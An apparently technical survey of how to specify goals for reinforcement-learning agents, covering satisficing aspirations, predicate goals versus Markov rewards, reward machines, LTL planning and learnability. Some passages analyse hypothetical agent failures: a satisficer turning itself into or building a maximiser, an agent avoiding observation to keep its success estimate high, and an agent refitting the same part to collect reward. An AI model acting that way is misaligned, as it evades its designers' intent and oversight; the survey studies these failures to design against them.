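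Stuart Armstrong, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), argued that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximiser. A maximising successor achieves at least as much expected utility as a satisficing one, so building it can be an easy way to reach the threshold. A commenter gave an example in which it is the only way. Sally wants an expected 9 paperclips. She enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected total at the start is 8.5. If she first turns herself into a maximiser, she will refuse the 9, and her expected total is 9. Dividing these numbers by ten gives an example with success probabilities.

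Another commenter replied that Sally doesn't need to rewrite herself if she chooses a whole policy in advance and follows it, as an updateless agent does. She can adopt the policy of refusing the 9. This answers the example but not the general worry, because an agent that cannot work out a good policy may still find it easiest to build a powerful maximiser and leave the work to it.

Requiring the agent to *stay* above the threshold causes a different problem. Armstrong notes that such an agent might blind itself once it has reached the required level, since its estimate can't fall without new information. For example, a repair agent that is 96% sure of success would have a reason not to look at the machine.

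Setting the threshold too high also causes problems. If the best any policy can achieve is 0.8, a threshold of 0.95 leaves no acceptable policy, and the agent needs another rule. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a learning rule that values each action by its share of past trials multiplied by its average result minus the aspiration level. When every action falls short, trying an action more often makes its value more negative, so the agent keeps switching to the others and never settles on one.

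### Aspirations with an upper limit

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) proposes agents that try to bring expected totals into a given range, which can have both a lower and an upper limit. For predicate goals, the expected totals are success probabilities. A designer can require, for example, that each desired event have a probability of at least α and each undesired event a probability of at most β.

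The agent tracks an *aspiration*, the range it still has to achieve, and updates it after every step. Suppose the repair agent has only two steps and aspires to a success probability of exactly 0.5.

1. With one step left, it can achieve anything from 0, by idling, to 0.8, by rushing. If it starts with careful, it can therefore achieve anything from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.8 = 0.82. This range contains 0.5, so it may choose careful.
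2. If the attempt fails, the new aspiration a must satisfy 0.1 + 0.9a = 0.5, so a = 4/9.
3. At the last step it rushes with probability 5/9 and otherwise idles, which succeeds with probability 0.8 · 5/9 = 4/9.

The total is 0.5, as required. A maximiser would be careful and then rush, which succeeds with probability 0.82 but breaks the machine with probability 0.18. The aspiring agent breaks it with probability only 0.1, so its policy also meets the aspiration "Done with probability at least 0.5, and Broken with probability at most 0.1".

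Dima and colleagues prove that their method always meets an aspiration that some policy can meet, if the model is correct, has finitely many states and never returns to a state it has left. The last condition matters because, without a deadline, an agent that aspires to a success probability of 0.5 could wait at every step. The aspiration would always remain achievable, but the agent's actual probability of success would be 0.

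Many policies usually meet the same aspiration, so the agent can choose a cautious one. Dima and colleagues suggest criteria such as staying close to a default policy learned from people, or avoiding states from which the agent could make the world very unpredictable. They advise against maximising these criteria too, and prefer that the agent choose partly at random, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. How well this works for powerful agents is an open question, since the proof covers the aspiration but not the safety criteria.

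An upper limit on success is a drawback when success has no side effects. An owner who can repair the machine harmlessly has no reason to want the repair to fail half the time. When the aspiration is for an expected total rather than a probability, extreme results can also meet it. For example, a coin toss that saves either all 1,000 patients or none meets an aspiration of 500 expected survivors. Dima and colleagues therefore suggest preferring actions that keep the variance low.

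Armstrong's objection is somewhat weaker here, because a maximising successor would overshoot the upper limit. But the limit applies only to the average probability of success. If a maximiser would succeed with probability 0.82, the agent can meet an aspiration of 0.5 by building one with probability 0.61 and otherwise doing nothing. To prevent this, the designer has to restrict the agent's actions as well as the success probability it aims for.

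## Predicates compared with step-by-step rewards

Most reinforcement learning uses rewards at each step, not predicates or utilities on whole histories. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which he stated in 2004, is that we can think of everything we mean by "goals and purposes" as maximising the expected sum of such rewards. If this is right, we can rewrite any predicate goal as a reward function.

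The hypothesis is nearly trivial if the reward for a step may depend on the whole prefix. Given a utility for every prefix, the designer can set the reward for each step to the change in utility. In practice, however, rewards are nearly always *Markov*, meaning they depend only on the current state, the action and the next state.

### The axioms behind a Markov reward

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) shows which preferences a Markov reward can represent. It starts from preferences over lotteries on *finite* histories. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some length on, the prefixes it produces are at least as good as the other's prefixes of the same length.

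Their theorem requires the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, *temporal γ-indifference*. Take two lotteries A and B over finite histories, and put the same step t in front of every history in both. The axiom requires this to multiply the difference in value between A and B by a number γ(t) between 0 and 1, which may depend on t but not on A or B. To express this without numerical values, Bowling and colleagues use mixtures, where t·A is A with t in front and ~ means "exactly as good as":

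1/(1+γ(t)) · (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) · B ~ 1/(1+γ(t)) · (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) · A

The five axioms hold exactly when each step t has a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) such that the utility

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

represents the preferences.

Some predicate goals satisfy all five axioms. Let a finite history be worth 1 if it contains Done and 0 otherwise. Adding a step in Waiting or Broken to the front of a history doesn't change its value, so such a step has r = 0 and γ = 1. A step in Done makes the history worth 1 whatever follows, so it has r = 1 and γ = 0. "Always not Broken" works the same way, with a reward of −1 for a step in Broken.

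The resulting order for "eventually Done" ranks always-careful above always-rush because, from the sixteenth attempt on, always-careful is more likely to have reached Done. This order differs slightly from the order by success probability, because it also ranks always-careful above "idle once, then always careful", which is one attempt behind at every length, even though both policies succeed with probability 1.

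Other predicate goals do not fit, for different reasons:

- *"The agent idles exactly once" violates the fifth axiom.* A history with one idle step is better than a history with none. Put an idle step in front of both, and the order reverses. Multiplying a difference by a number that is at least 0 can never reverse it.
- *A threshold on the success probability violates independence.* Under the earlier rule "eventual repair at least 0.9, then speed", the owner prefers always-careful to always-rush, but prefers a coin toss between the two to always-careful. Bowling and colleagues show that constraints of this kind can also violate continuity.
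- *"The agent idles infinitely often" fails before the axioms apply*, because no preferences over finite histories can reproduce it.

To see why the last of these fails, suppose the machine is Done, so that the agent's own actions determine the rest of the history. Fix one history that satisfies the predicate. Another history would then satisfy the predicate exactly when, from some length on, it is exactly as good as the fixed one. Call a prefix good if it is exactly as good as the fixed history's prefix of the same length. The predicate would be true exactly when all but finitely many prefixes are good, which is the definition of a persistence predicate, but "infinitely often" is not a persistence predicate.

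### The discount factor in the repair example

Bowling and colleagues let the discount vary from step to step, but most learning algorithms use one fixed γ below 1. Suppose the repair example pays 1 for the step that reaches Done, undiscounted if this is the first step. Always-rush is then worth 0.8. If x is the value of always-careful, then x = 0.1 + 0.9γx, so

x = 0.1 / (1 − 0.9γ).

For γ = 0.9 this is about 0.53, and the agent rushes. For γ = 0.99 it is about 0.92, and the agent is careful. The two policies are equally good at γ = 35/36, or about 0.972.

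If a careful attempt succeeds with probability p instead of 0.1, always-careful is better when γ is above (1 − 1.25p)/(1 − p), for p below 0.8. This threshold tends to 1 as p tends to 0:

| Chance that a careful attempt succeeds | The agent is careful if γ is above |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.972 |
| 0.01 | 0.9975 |
| 0.001 | 0.99975 |

Always-careful reaches Done with probability 1 in all four cases. But for every γ below 1, there is some workshop in which the agent rushes. With γ = 0.99, it rushes whenever careful attempts succeed less than about 3.8% of the time.

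Changing the rewards instead of γ fixes this problem but creates another. A penalty of 5 for breaking the machine makes rushing worth 0.8 − 0.2 · 5 = −0.2, so the agent is careful for every γ above 0 and every p. But if the careful action is removed, rushing is the only way to reach Done, and the agent idles instead because idling is worth 0.

Even in a single known environment, no discounted reward ranks all policies by their probability of reaching Done. An agent that is careful with probability ε at each step and otherwise idles reaches Done with probability 1 for every ε above 0, so all these policies would need the same value. A discounted sum with bounded rewards changes continuously with the policy, so always-idle, the limit as ε tends to 0, would also have that value, even though it never reaches Done.

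### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

There are other cases like the repair example. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, an order on policies, or an order on histories of a fixed length. For each kind of task, they prove that some environment has a task that no Markov reward expresses. They consider only deterministic, memoryless policies.

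One of their examples amounts to a robot that alternates between two rooms and presses a red or a green button in each. It must never press the same colour twice in a row, which is a safety predicate. Two memoryless policies satisfy this predicate, one pressing red in the first room and green in the second, and the other doing the reverse. If a reward makes both policies optimal, then both colours are optimal in both rooms, so always pressing red is also optimal, even though this violates the predicate. Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to the fifth axiom, and it disappears if the state includes the last colour pressed.

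In another example, the designer accepts one policy and rejects a second that differs from it only in a state the agent never reaches. No predicate goal can express that preference either, because the two policies produce the same histories with the same probabilities.

To find out how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no reward that made exactly their policies optimal. A linear program can find a suitable reward, or show that there is none, in polynomial time. But it needs a model of the environment, and a task that has a suitable reward in each of several environments may have no single reward that works in all of them.

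The answer also depends on what it means to express a task. As Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out, some reward makes any given deterministic, memoryless policy optimal. One can pay 1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes, as in Shah's construction. They therefore require the reward to rank *all* policies correctly, because a learning algorithm rarely finds the best policy and needs to know which of two imperfect ones is better. By this standard they find three limitations:

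- *Several objectives.* If each objective has its own reward, a single reward can express only a weighted sum of them. Strict priorities, thresholds and "maximise the worst result" are impossible except in degenerate cases.
- *Risk.* Someone may prefer a sure 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. A utility function on whole histories can express this by applying a concave function to the total. But if γ is at least 0.5, no Markov reward gives the transformed totals on all histories, because the only order-preserving changes it allows are rescaling and adding a constant.
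- *Possibility.* An example is "always be able to return to the start". In each environment some reward expresses this, but no single reward does so in all of them.

Predicates share the last limitation, because the ability to return depends on what else could have happened.

Predicates are not more expressive than rewards in every respect, either. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Subramani, Williams and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying objectives by which orderings of memoryless policies they can express. They prove that LTL, long-run average reward and discounted rewards with a finite memory can each express something that the other two cannot. For example, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 can strictly rank three guaranteed outcomes, which an LTL formula cannot do because it has only two values. Some of the 17 formalisms can express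 everything that those below them can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect none of these is practical to optimise in general.

### Translating predicates into rewards

A designer can still write a predicate and have a program turn it into rewards. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2021) describe *Mungojerrie*, a software tool for testing such translations. They say that writing rewards by hand is like programming in assembly language, and that the translation is like compiling.

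*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reduces omega-regular predicates to reachability. An automaton reads the history and marks certain steps, so that the predicate is true if marked steps keep occurring forever. At each marked step, the agent moves to an extra target state with a small probability 1 − ζ and gets a reward of 1 for reaching it. If a history has infinitely many marked steps, the agent reaches the target with probability 1. If it has only n marked steps, the predicate is false, but the agent still gets the reward with probability 1 − ζⁿ.

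If some policy satisfies the predicate with probability 1, any ζ between 0 and 1 will identify the policies that do. Otherwise ζ must be close enough to 1. Suppose the goal is to inspect a machine infinitely often. The agent can use a disposable kit that lasts for ten inspections, or order a permanent instrument that arrives with probability 0.5. Only the instrument gives any chance of success. With ζ = 0.9, the kit is worth 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, and the agent picks the kit. With ζ = 0.99, the kit is worth about 0.10, and the agent orders the instrument. A kit with more inspections would need a higher ζ, so the right setting depends on an environment the agent does not yet know. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, criticizes existing methods with optimality guarantees because it is unclear how to choose their key settings and because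 they need a great deal of data.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) avoids such a setting by using the long-run average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. For instance, with a reward of 1 for every step in Done, the average is 1 if the machine is ever repaired and 0 if it is not, so the expected average equals the probability of success.

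Markov rewards are not always enough for this. Suppose a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. It drives on forever after that visit, so its average reward depends only on the later steps. A car that takes those same steps but never visits the station gets the same average. A *reward machine* solves the problem. It is a finite automaton that reads each step, updates its state and gives a reward that depends on that state. Here it has three states, for no visits, one visit and more than one, and it gives a reward of 1 per step in the state for one visit.

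Le and colleagues prove that every omega-regular predicate has such a translation, and that one can construct it without knowing the transition probabilities:

1. The reward machine tracks the automaton for the predicate and records every transition that has occurred so far.
2. From this record it computes where the agent could stay forever while satisfying the predicate, and it fixes one way of acting there.
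3. It pays 1 for each step in such a region while the agent acts in that way. If the agent departs from it, the payments stop until a new transition occurs.

Without the fixed way of acting, the agent could collect reward in the right region while circling through a part of it that does not satisfy the predicate. With it, no policy's average reward exceeds its success probability. Also, for any policy, some policy has an average reward at least as high as the first one's success probability. A policy within ε of the best average reward is therefore within ε of the best success probability.

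The drawback is the size of the record, which makes the number of machine states exponential. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities, the reward machine needs only about as many states as the automaton.

The agent also has to maximise an average. Le and colleagues do this by solving a series of discounted problems with γ = 1 − 1/k for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the repair example, γ passes the threshold of 35/36 when k exceeds 36, but if careful attempts succeed only once in a thousand, k has to exceed 3,996. The agent eventually finds a best policy, but there is no general bound on how long this takes.

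| Reward for an omega-regular predicate | What it needs |
|---|---|
| discounted sum | a discount factor chosen to suit the transition probabilities |
| Hahn and colleagues' target state | ζ close enough to 1, unless success with probability 1 is possible |
| average reward, small reward machine | knowledge of which transitions are possible |
| average reward, general reward machine | exponentially many machine states |

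### Reward machines with more memory

Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018 for ordinary reinforcement learning, with discounted rewards. The agent sees the machine's state as well as the environment's, so it can tell which stage of a task it has reached. Learning algorithms that use this structure often need much less experience.

A finite machine cannot count without limit, so it cannot check "at no time has the agent rushed more often than it has been careful". *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack, a memory in which only the top item is accessible. To check this predicate, the machine puts an item on the stack for each careful action and removes one for each rush. A rush when the stack is empty violates the predicate.

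In their example, an agent has to find treasure in a maze and then leave by retracing its path. The machine adds each move to a stack on the way in and removes them one by one on the way out. This can make learning harder, because a policy that depends on the whole stack has to handle every possible sequence of moves, and there are about 1.4 million for paths of up to ten moves in four directions. But the agent only needs to know which move to undo next, so it can do equally well by looking at the top item, which leaves five possibilities, including an empty stack. A reward machine can also use counters instead of a stack. With two or more counters, it can recognise anything that a computer program can, but the number of counter values again enlarges the learning problem.

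*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a language with variables. It can require, for example, that after moving north some distance, an agent next moves south the same distance. After every step a monitor gives one of four verdicts: true, currently true, currently false or false. "True" and "false" are final, as when a prefix confirms or refutes a predicate. "Eventually Done" is currently false while the machine is waiting, and becomes true when the repair succeeds. The designer can attach a different reward to each verdict and to each stage of the task.

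### Which is easier for people to use?

Researchers often assume that non-experts find goals easier to specify than rewards. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested this in *Goals vs. Rewards* with 30 people, 21 of whom had never taken a course on AI. In this study, a goal is a list of facts that should be true at the end, which is much more limited than a predicate on histories. A reward is a table that assigns points for taking an action while some fact is true.

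Fifteen of the participants watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car carrying a passenger. For each video they wrote a goal and a reward that would produce the same behaviour. The other fifteen saw a goal or a reward and chose which of three videos it would lead to. Two follow-up studies repeated the writing task. The first had five people and used videos that highlighted when facts became false. The second had fifteen people, who gave points only for facts, not for actions.

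| Task | Correct with goals | Correct with rewards |
|---|---|---|
| writing, main study | 17.8% | 46.7% |
| writing, highlighted videos | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| writing, points for facts only | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| predicting behaviour | 93.3% | 91.1% |

Goals scored low in the main study mostly because people listed facts that were true along the way but not at the end, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot had since put it down. They were describing a sequence of events, which a list of facts about the final state cannot express. The temporal formula "eventually the robot holds the suitcase, and later the suitcase is at its destination" would express what they apparently meant. The study did not test whether people could write such formulas.

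The scoring was also somewhat stricter for goals. A reward that allowed the right behaviour along with others still counted as correct, while a goal with a missing fact did not. Without these lenient cases, rewards would have scored 37.8% in the main study, still about twice the score for goals.

People nevertheless preferred goals, and thirteen of the fifteen who wrote specifications in the main study found them easier. Writing a reward took about 80% longer than writing a goal, and participants rated its workload at 12.7 on a scale from 0 to 20, compared with 9.4 for goals. When people predicted behaviour, time and workload did not differ significantly between goals and rewards. Rani and colleagues call the results preliminary because the tasks were simple and involved no randomness, and because uncontrolled factors such as fatigue may have affected the answers.

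### What rewards offer in return

An agent can learn from a reward that it is making progress. If a repair consists of replacing ten parts, "eventually Done" gives a learning agent no information until all ten are in place, which may never happen by trial and error. A reward of 1 for each part fitted would help, but the agent could then get more reward by taking the same part out and refitting it.

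*Potential-based shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999, prevents this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), such as the number of parts in place, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The additions telescope:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

The total is the same for every history with the same starting state, so the best policies do not change. A designer can also apply this method to a reward that comes from a predicate, using Φ to measure progress through the stages of a reward machine.

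Rewards also make it easy to penalize each attempt. Suppose a repair is worth 1, each attempt subtracts c, and there is no discounting. Always-careful needs ten attempts on average, so it is worth 1 − 10c, while always-rush is worth 0.8 − c. Rushing is better if c is above about 0.022. "Eventually Done" does not include this penalty. The hidden draw could be used to build it into a predicate, but a reward of −c per attempt is much simpler to write.

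Discounting adds a preference for speed, which removes procrastination from the repair example. Idling once before rushing lowers the value from 0.8 to 0.8γ, so an agent that plans to rush does so immediately.

The preference for speed can also reflect a fact about the environment. Suppose the owner scraps the machine with probability 1 − γ after each unsuccessful careful attempt. Always-careful then repairs it in time with probability 0.1/(1 − 0.9γ), the same as the discounted value above. With a 3% risk of scrapping, this is 0.787, and rushing is more likely to succeed. The discounted agent is therefore pursuing a predicate goal, "Done before the machine is scrapped", in a different environment model. If the owner has no plans to scrap the machine and does not mind waiting, that model is wrong and rushing is a mistake.

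## Finding a policy by planning or learning

An agent that knows its environment's transition probabilities can often compute a best policy for an LTL goal without translating the goal into rewards. If it has to learn those probabilities from experience, then for most LTL goals no amount of experience fixed in advance guarantees a good policy.

### Planning with a known model

*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) outlines the standard method for finite models. For the goal "Done is eventually reached and Broken never is" in the repair example, the method has four steps.

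1. *Turn the formula into an automaton.* The automaton reads the history one state at a time and updates a memory. For this goal the memory has three values. It is "open" at the start, becomes "fixed" when the machine is first Done, and becomes "failed" for good at the first break. A history satisfies the goal exactly when the memory is "fixed" infinitely often, so "fixed" is the *accepting* value.
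2. *Run the automaton alongside the environment.* This gives a larger process, the *product*, whose states are pairs of a machine state and a memory value. Of the nine pairs, only (Waiting, open), (Done, fixed) and (Broken, failed) can occur.
3. *Find the end components.* An end component is a set of states, with some of their actions, in which the agent can stay forever and can get from any state to any other. Here there are three: (Waiting, open) with idle, (Done, fixed) with every action, and (Broken, failed) with every action. Only (Done, fixed) contains the accepting value.
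4. *Maximise the probability of reaching an accepting end component.* This is a reachability problem, and its solution here is always-careful, with success probability 1.

The method works because, under any policy, the states and actions that occur infinitely often in a finite process form an end component with probability 1. So the agent succeeds if it reaches an accepting component and then stays there, visiting all of its states again and again.

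In the repair example, the memory adds no information to the state because a broken machine never recovers. If careful could repair a broken machine, the pair (Done, failed) could also occur, and the product would distinguish it from (Done, fixed).

Some automata include transitions that amount to guesses about the future. Jackermeier and Abate give an example for the formula "a holds from some point on, or b holds at some time". If b occurs, the automaton moves to an accepting state and stays there. No prefix shows that a will hold from then on, so the automaton can also jump, at any time, to a state that accepts only if a holds at every later step. In the product, this jump becomes an extra action, and the agent decides when to take it.

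Idling complicates step 4. One way to compute the highest probability of reaching a target is to keep a lower bound L and an upper bound U for each state and improve both repeatedly. For Waiting, L starts at 0 and rises to 0.8, 0.82, 0.838 and so on, towards 1. U starts at 1. Without the careful action, the correct value is 0.8, but U stays at 1 forever because its update is max(0.8, U), where the U comes from idle.

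*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) describes the remedy of merging each end component into a single state that keeps only the actions that leave it. Merging Waiting with its idle loop deletes the idle action, and U drops to 0.8 at once. With the careful action restored, L comes within 0.01 of U after 30 rounds, and careful is the only action that attains the maximum. Merging also prevents procrastination, since the agent can no longer choose an action that preserves value without making progress.

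### What planning costs

For the usual kinds of automata, a program can compute a best policy in time polynomial in the size of the product, as Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) note in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*. For plain reachability, the product is hardly larger than the environment, so planning takes time polynomial in the size of the environment.

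In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the formula's length n, growing like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which exceeds 4 billion for n = 5. No algorithm can avoid this in general, because the problem has a matching lower bound. In practice, formulas are usually short and environments large, and computation time grows only polynomially with the size of the environment.

Planning becomes much harder when the agent sees only part of the state. *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for *robust* processes, in which the agent knows only a range for each transition probability and an adversary picks a value from that range at every step. If a careful attempt succeeds with probability between 0.05 and 0.15, the always-careful policy still reaches Done with probability 1. If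 the range is from 0 to 0.15, the adversary can pick 0 every time, so the highest probability the agent can guarantee is 0.8, by rushing.

They prove that these processes are equivalent to two-player games with limited information. In one direction of the proof, the adversary's choice from a range becomes an opponent's random choice among the extreme points of that range. Known results about the games therefore also apply to the processes. The table compares the results for an agent that sees only part of the state, while its adversary sees everything, with those for the fully observed case.

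| Can the agent guarantee ... | Reachability, fully observed | Reachability, partly observed | Any omega-regular goal, partly observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| success in every history? | linear time | exponential time | exponential time |
| success with probability 1? | linear time | exponential time | undecidable |
| probabilities as close to 1 as desired? | linear time | undecidable | undecidable |
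| at least a given probability? | NP ∩ coNP | undecidable | undecidable |

"NP ∩ coNP" means that every yes or no answer has a short certificate, although nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. The two middle rows differ in cases like the drying glue. For reachability under partial observation, a program can decide whether some policy achieves probability 1, but no program can always decide whether policies come arbitrarily close to 1. If the adversary's view is also limited, it is an open problem whether a program can decide if some policy achieves probability 1.

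The problem in the last row is undecidable even without an adversary. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no program can always decide whether some plan reaches a goal with more than a given probability in an ordinary partially observed process. A program can search through longer and longer plans and report any that passes the threshold, but if none does, the search may never end.

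The same limit applies to rewards. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) shows that the corresponding threshold questions are undecidable for total reward and long-run average reward under partial observation. With discounting, a program can approximate the best expected value to any precision, but it cannot always decide whether that value exceeds an exact threshold. With a fixed last step, the questions are decidable but hard.

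### One unknown probability

Suppose an agent knows everything about the repair example except the probability p that a careful attempt succeeds. If p = 0, the always-careful policy never succeeds, and rushing is best, with success probability 0.8. If p is positive, however small, the always-careful policy succeeds with probability 1.

The agent may practise on as many machines as it likes before it faces the real one. If it makes 1,000 careful attempts, all of them will certainly fail if p = 0, and all of them will fail with probability 0.999 if p is one in a million. The agent can therefore barely tell the two cases apart, yet they require opposite policies. Rushing by mistake lowers the probability of success by 0.2, and being careful by mistake lowers it by 0.8. More practice doesn't solve this, because for any number of attempts there is a smaller positive p that would almost certainly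 produce the same failures.

Hedging helps only a little. An agent could be careful for a long time and then rush, but if p is small enough, the careful attempts will almost certainly fail and its success probability is again about 0.8. It could also rush with probability x and otherwise be careful forever. Its success probability is then 0.8x if p = 0 and 1 − 0.2x if p is positive, so it falls short of the best policy by 0.8(1 − x) in the first case and 0.2x in the second. The larger shortfall is smallest at x = 0.8, where both are 0.16. No policy can guarantee a smaller shortfall for every p.

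This happens because always-careful succeeds with probability 1 for every positive p, however small, but with probability 0 when p is 0. An error in estimating p does no harm as long as the agent is right about whether p is positive.

### Which goals can be learned

A learning algorithm is usually required to be *probably approximately correct* (PAC). The user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. After some number N of samples, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a policy whose success probability is within ε of the best possible. N may depend on ε, δ, the goal and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which nobody knows beforehand.

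Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL goal is learnable in this sense if and only if there is a number n such that the first n steps of any history determine whether it meets the goal. By the deadline theorem, these are the goals that a program can decide on every history. "Done within 22 attempts" is learnable, while "eventually Done" and "always not Broken" are not.

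Their proof uses two environments with the same two actions. In one, the first action leads to the target with probability p and the second leads to a dead end with probability p. In the other, the actions are swapped. Otherwise nothing happens. Until the learner sees one of the rare transitions, it can only guess which environment it is in. From this they derive a lower bound on the number of samples:

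N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.1, the learner needs at least 16 samples if p = 0.1, at least 1,609 if p = 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. As p tends to 0, the bound grows without limit, so no single N works for every environment.

To extend this from reachability to every other goal without a deadline, Yang and colleagues look for a repeating history whose verdict can still be reversed after any number of repetitions:

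- A machine that waits forever satisfies "always not Broken", but after any number of steps it could break.
- A machine that waits forever fails "eventually Done", but after any number of steps it could be repaired.

They prove that every LTL goal that is not a guarantee predicate has a history of the first kind, and every one that is not a safety predicate has a history of the second kind. For every goal except those that are both guarantee and safety predicates, one can therefore build a pair of environments in which the machine leaves the repeating loop with the tiny probability p, which makes learning the goal at least as hard as the reachability problem above.

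Goals with a deadline avoid this problem because tiny probabilities hardly affect them. If p is one in a million, the chance that at least one of 21 careful attempts succeeds is only about 0.00002, so an agent that treats p as 0 and rushes at once loses almost nothing.

At about the same time, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no PAC algorithm exists for safety goals, and their proof adapts to reachability. They attribute this to a lack of *robustness*. A goal is robust if the best policy for a sufficiently accurate model is also nearly best in the real environment. For example, a machine might have two modes, one that never breaks it and one that breaks it with probability one in a million per day. If a slightly wrong model swaps the two, the best policy for that model satisfies "always not Broken" in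 the real environment with probability 0 instead of 1. Discounted rewards are robust, because a break in the distant future hardly changes the total.

These worst-case results rule out a guarantee that covers all environments, but an algorithm may still do well in the environments people care about. The 2021 framework paper notes that algorithms for LTL goals work well in practice, and suggests that realistic environments may have extra structure that makes learning possible.

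### Knowing more about the environment

The guarantee returns if the agent knows a lower limit on the positive transition probabilities. If it knows that p is either 0 or at least 0.01, it can conclude after 299 failed attempts that p = 0, with at most a 5% chance of missing a positive p. In 2014, Tomáš Brázdil and colleagues gave a learning algorithm based on such a limit.

Knowing which transitions are possible is not always enough to choose a policy. It is enough in the original example, where an agent that knows p is positive can be careful forever. But suppose each careful attempt repairs the machine with probability p and breaks it with probability q. Always being careful then succeeds with probability p/(p + q). If p is nine in a million and q is one in a million, this is 0.9 and the agent should be careful. If the values are swapped, it is 0.1 and the agent should rush. The possible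 transitions are the same in both cases, and the agent still needs a great many attempts to see even one repair or breakage.

Perez and colleagues use a different quantity, the *ε-recurrence time*. For a given policy, this is the smallest number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the history has visited at least twice every state of some region that it can never leave. By then, the agent has probably seen what will keep happening forever. An environment's recurrence time is the largest recurrence time among its deterministic, memoryless policies.

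For ε = 0.03, the repair example has a recurrence time of 35 steps. This number comes from always-careful, which needs 34 attempts to reach Done with probability at least 0.97 and one more step to be there twice. If careful attempts succeeded once in a thousand times, the recurrence time would be about 3,500. So an agent that knows T is at most 35 can rule out very small positive values of p.

A limit on the transition probabilities also gives a limit on T, but a loose one. If S is the number of states and p_min the smallest positive probability, Perez and colleagues prove that

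T ≤ 2S · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_minˢ), with the exponent s equal to S.

For the repair example, with S = 3 and p_min = 0.1, this gives about 25,000 steps instead of 35.

Their algorithm optimistically treats any action it has tried fewer than k times in a state as if that action led straight to success. It computes the best policy for this optimistic model, follows it for T steps, updates its counts and starts again. Rarely tried actions look attractive in this model, so the agent tries them until it has enough data. The algorithm stops when its policy can no longer reach such an action within T steps. With a suitable k, the final policy is within 6ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ, and the number of samples grows only polynomially with T, 1/ε and the numbers of states and actions.

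An agent can also start from a prior over p, such as one that gives probability ½ to p = 0 and spreads the rest evenly over the values between 0 and 1. "Careful n times, then rush" then succeeds with probability 0.9 − 0.1/(n + 1), which is 0.89 for n = 9 and 0.899 for n = 99. Each further careful attempt before rushing raises this probability, but always-careful succeeds with probability only 0.5, so, as with the drying glue, no policy is best. The agent can still get as close to 0.9 as it likes by choosing a large enough n, but this guarantee depends on the prior being accurate.

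### Changing the goal or the guarantee

Another remedy is to build discounting into the logic. In the version that Alur and Bastani's group studies, each history gets a value between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. If Done first occurs at step n, "eventually Done" has the value λⁿ, for a discount factor λ below 1. If Broken first occurs at step n, "always not Broken" has the value 1 − λⁿ. The value of "A and B" is the smaller of the values of A and B. Agents therefore prefer earlier success and later failure.

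This makes learning possible because it removes the jump at p = 0. With λ = 0.99, rushing is best both when p = 0 and when p is one in a million. But it also changes the goal. As with discounted rewards, the agent also rushes in workshops where careful attempts succeed too rarely.

Discounting can also give a history positive value when the goal contradicts itself. No history satisfies "always not Broken, and eventually Broken", but with λ = 0.99, a history in which the machine first breaks at step 69 has a value of almost 0.5, the highest possible. An agent with this goal would keep the machine intact for 69 steps and then break it.

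| Goal language | Memory a best policy may need | Best policy for a known model | PAC learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | finite | computable | only for goals with a deadline |
| discounted LTL, one discount factor | finite | computable | possible |
| discounted LTL, several discount factors | infinite | open in 2023 | possible |

Deadlines and discounting both work because they make the distant future count for little or nothing. In their later paper on computable objectives, Yang and colleagues prove that this property, uniform continuity, is enough for PAC learning.

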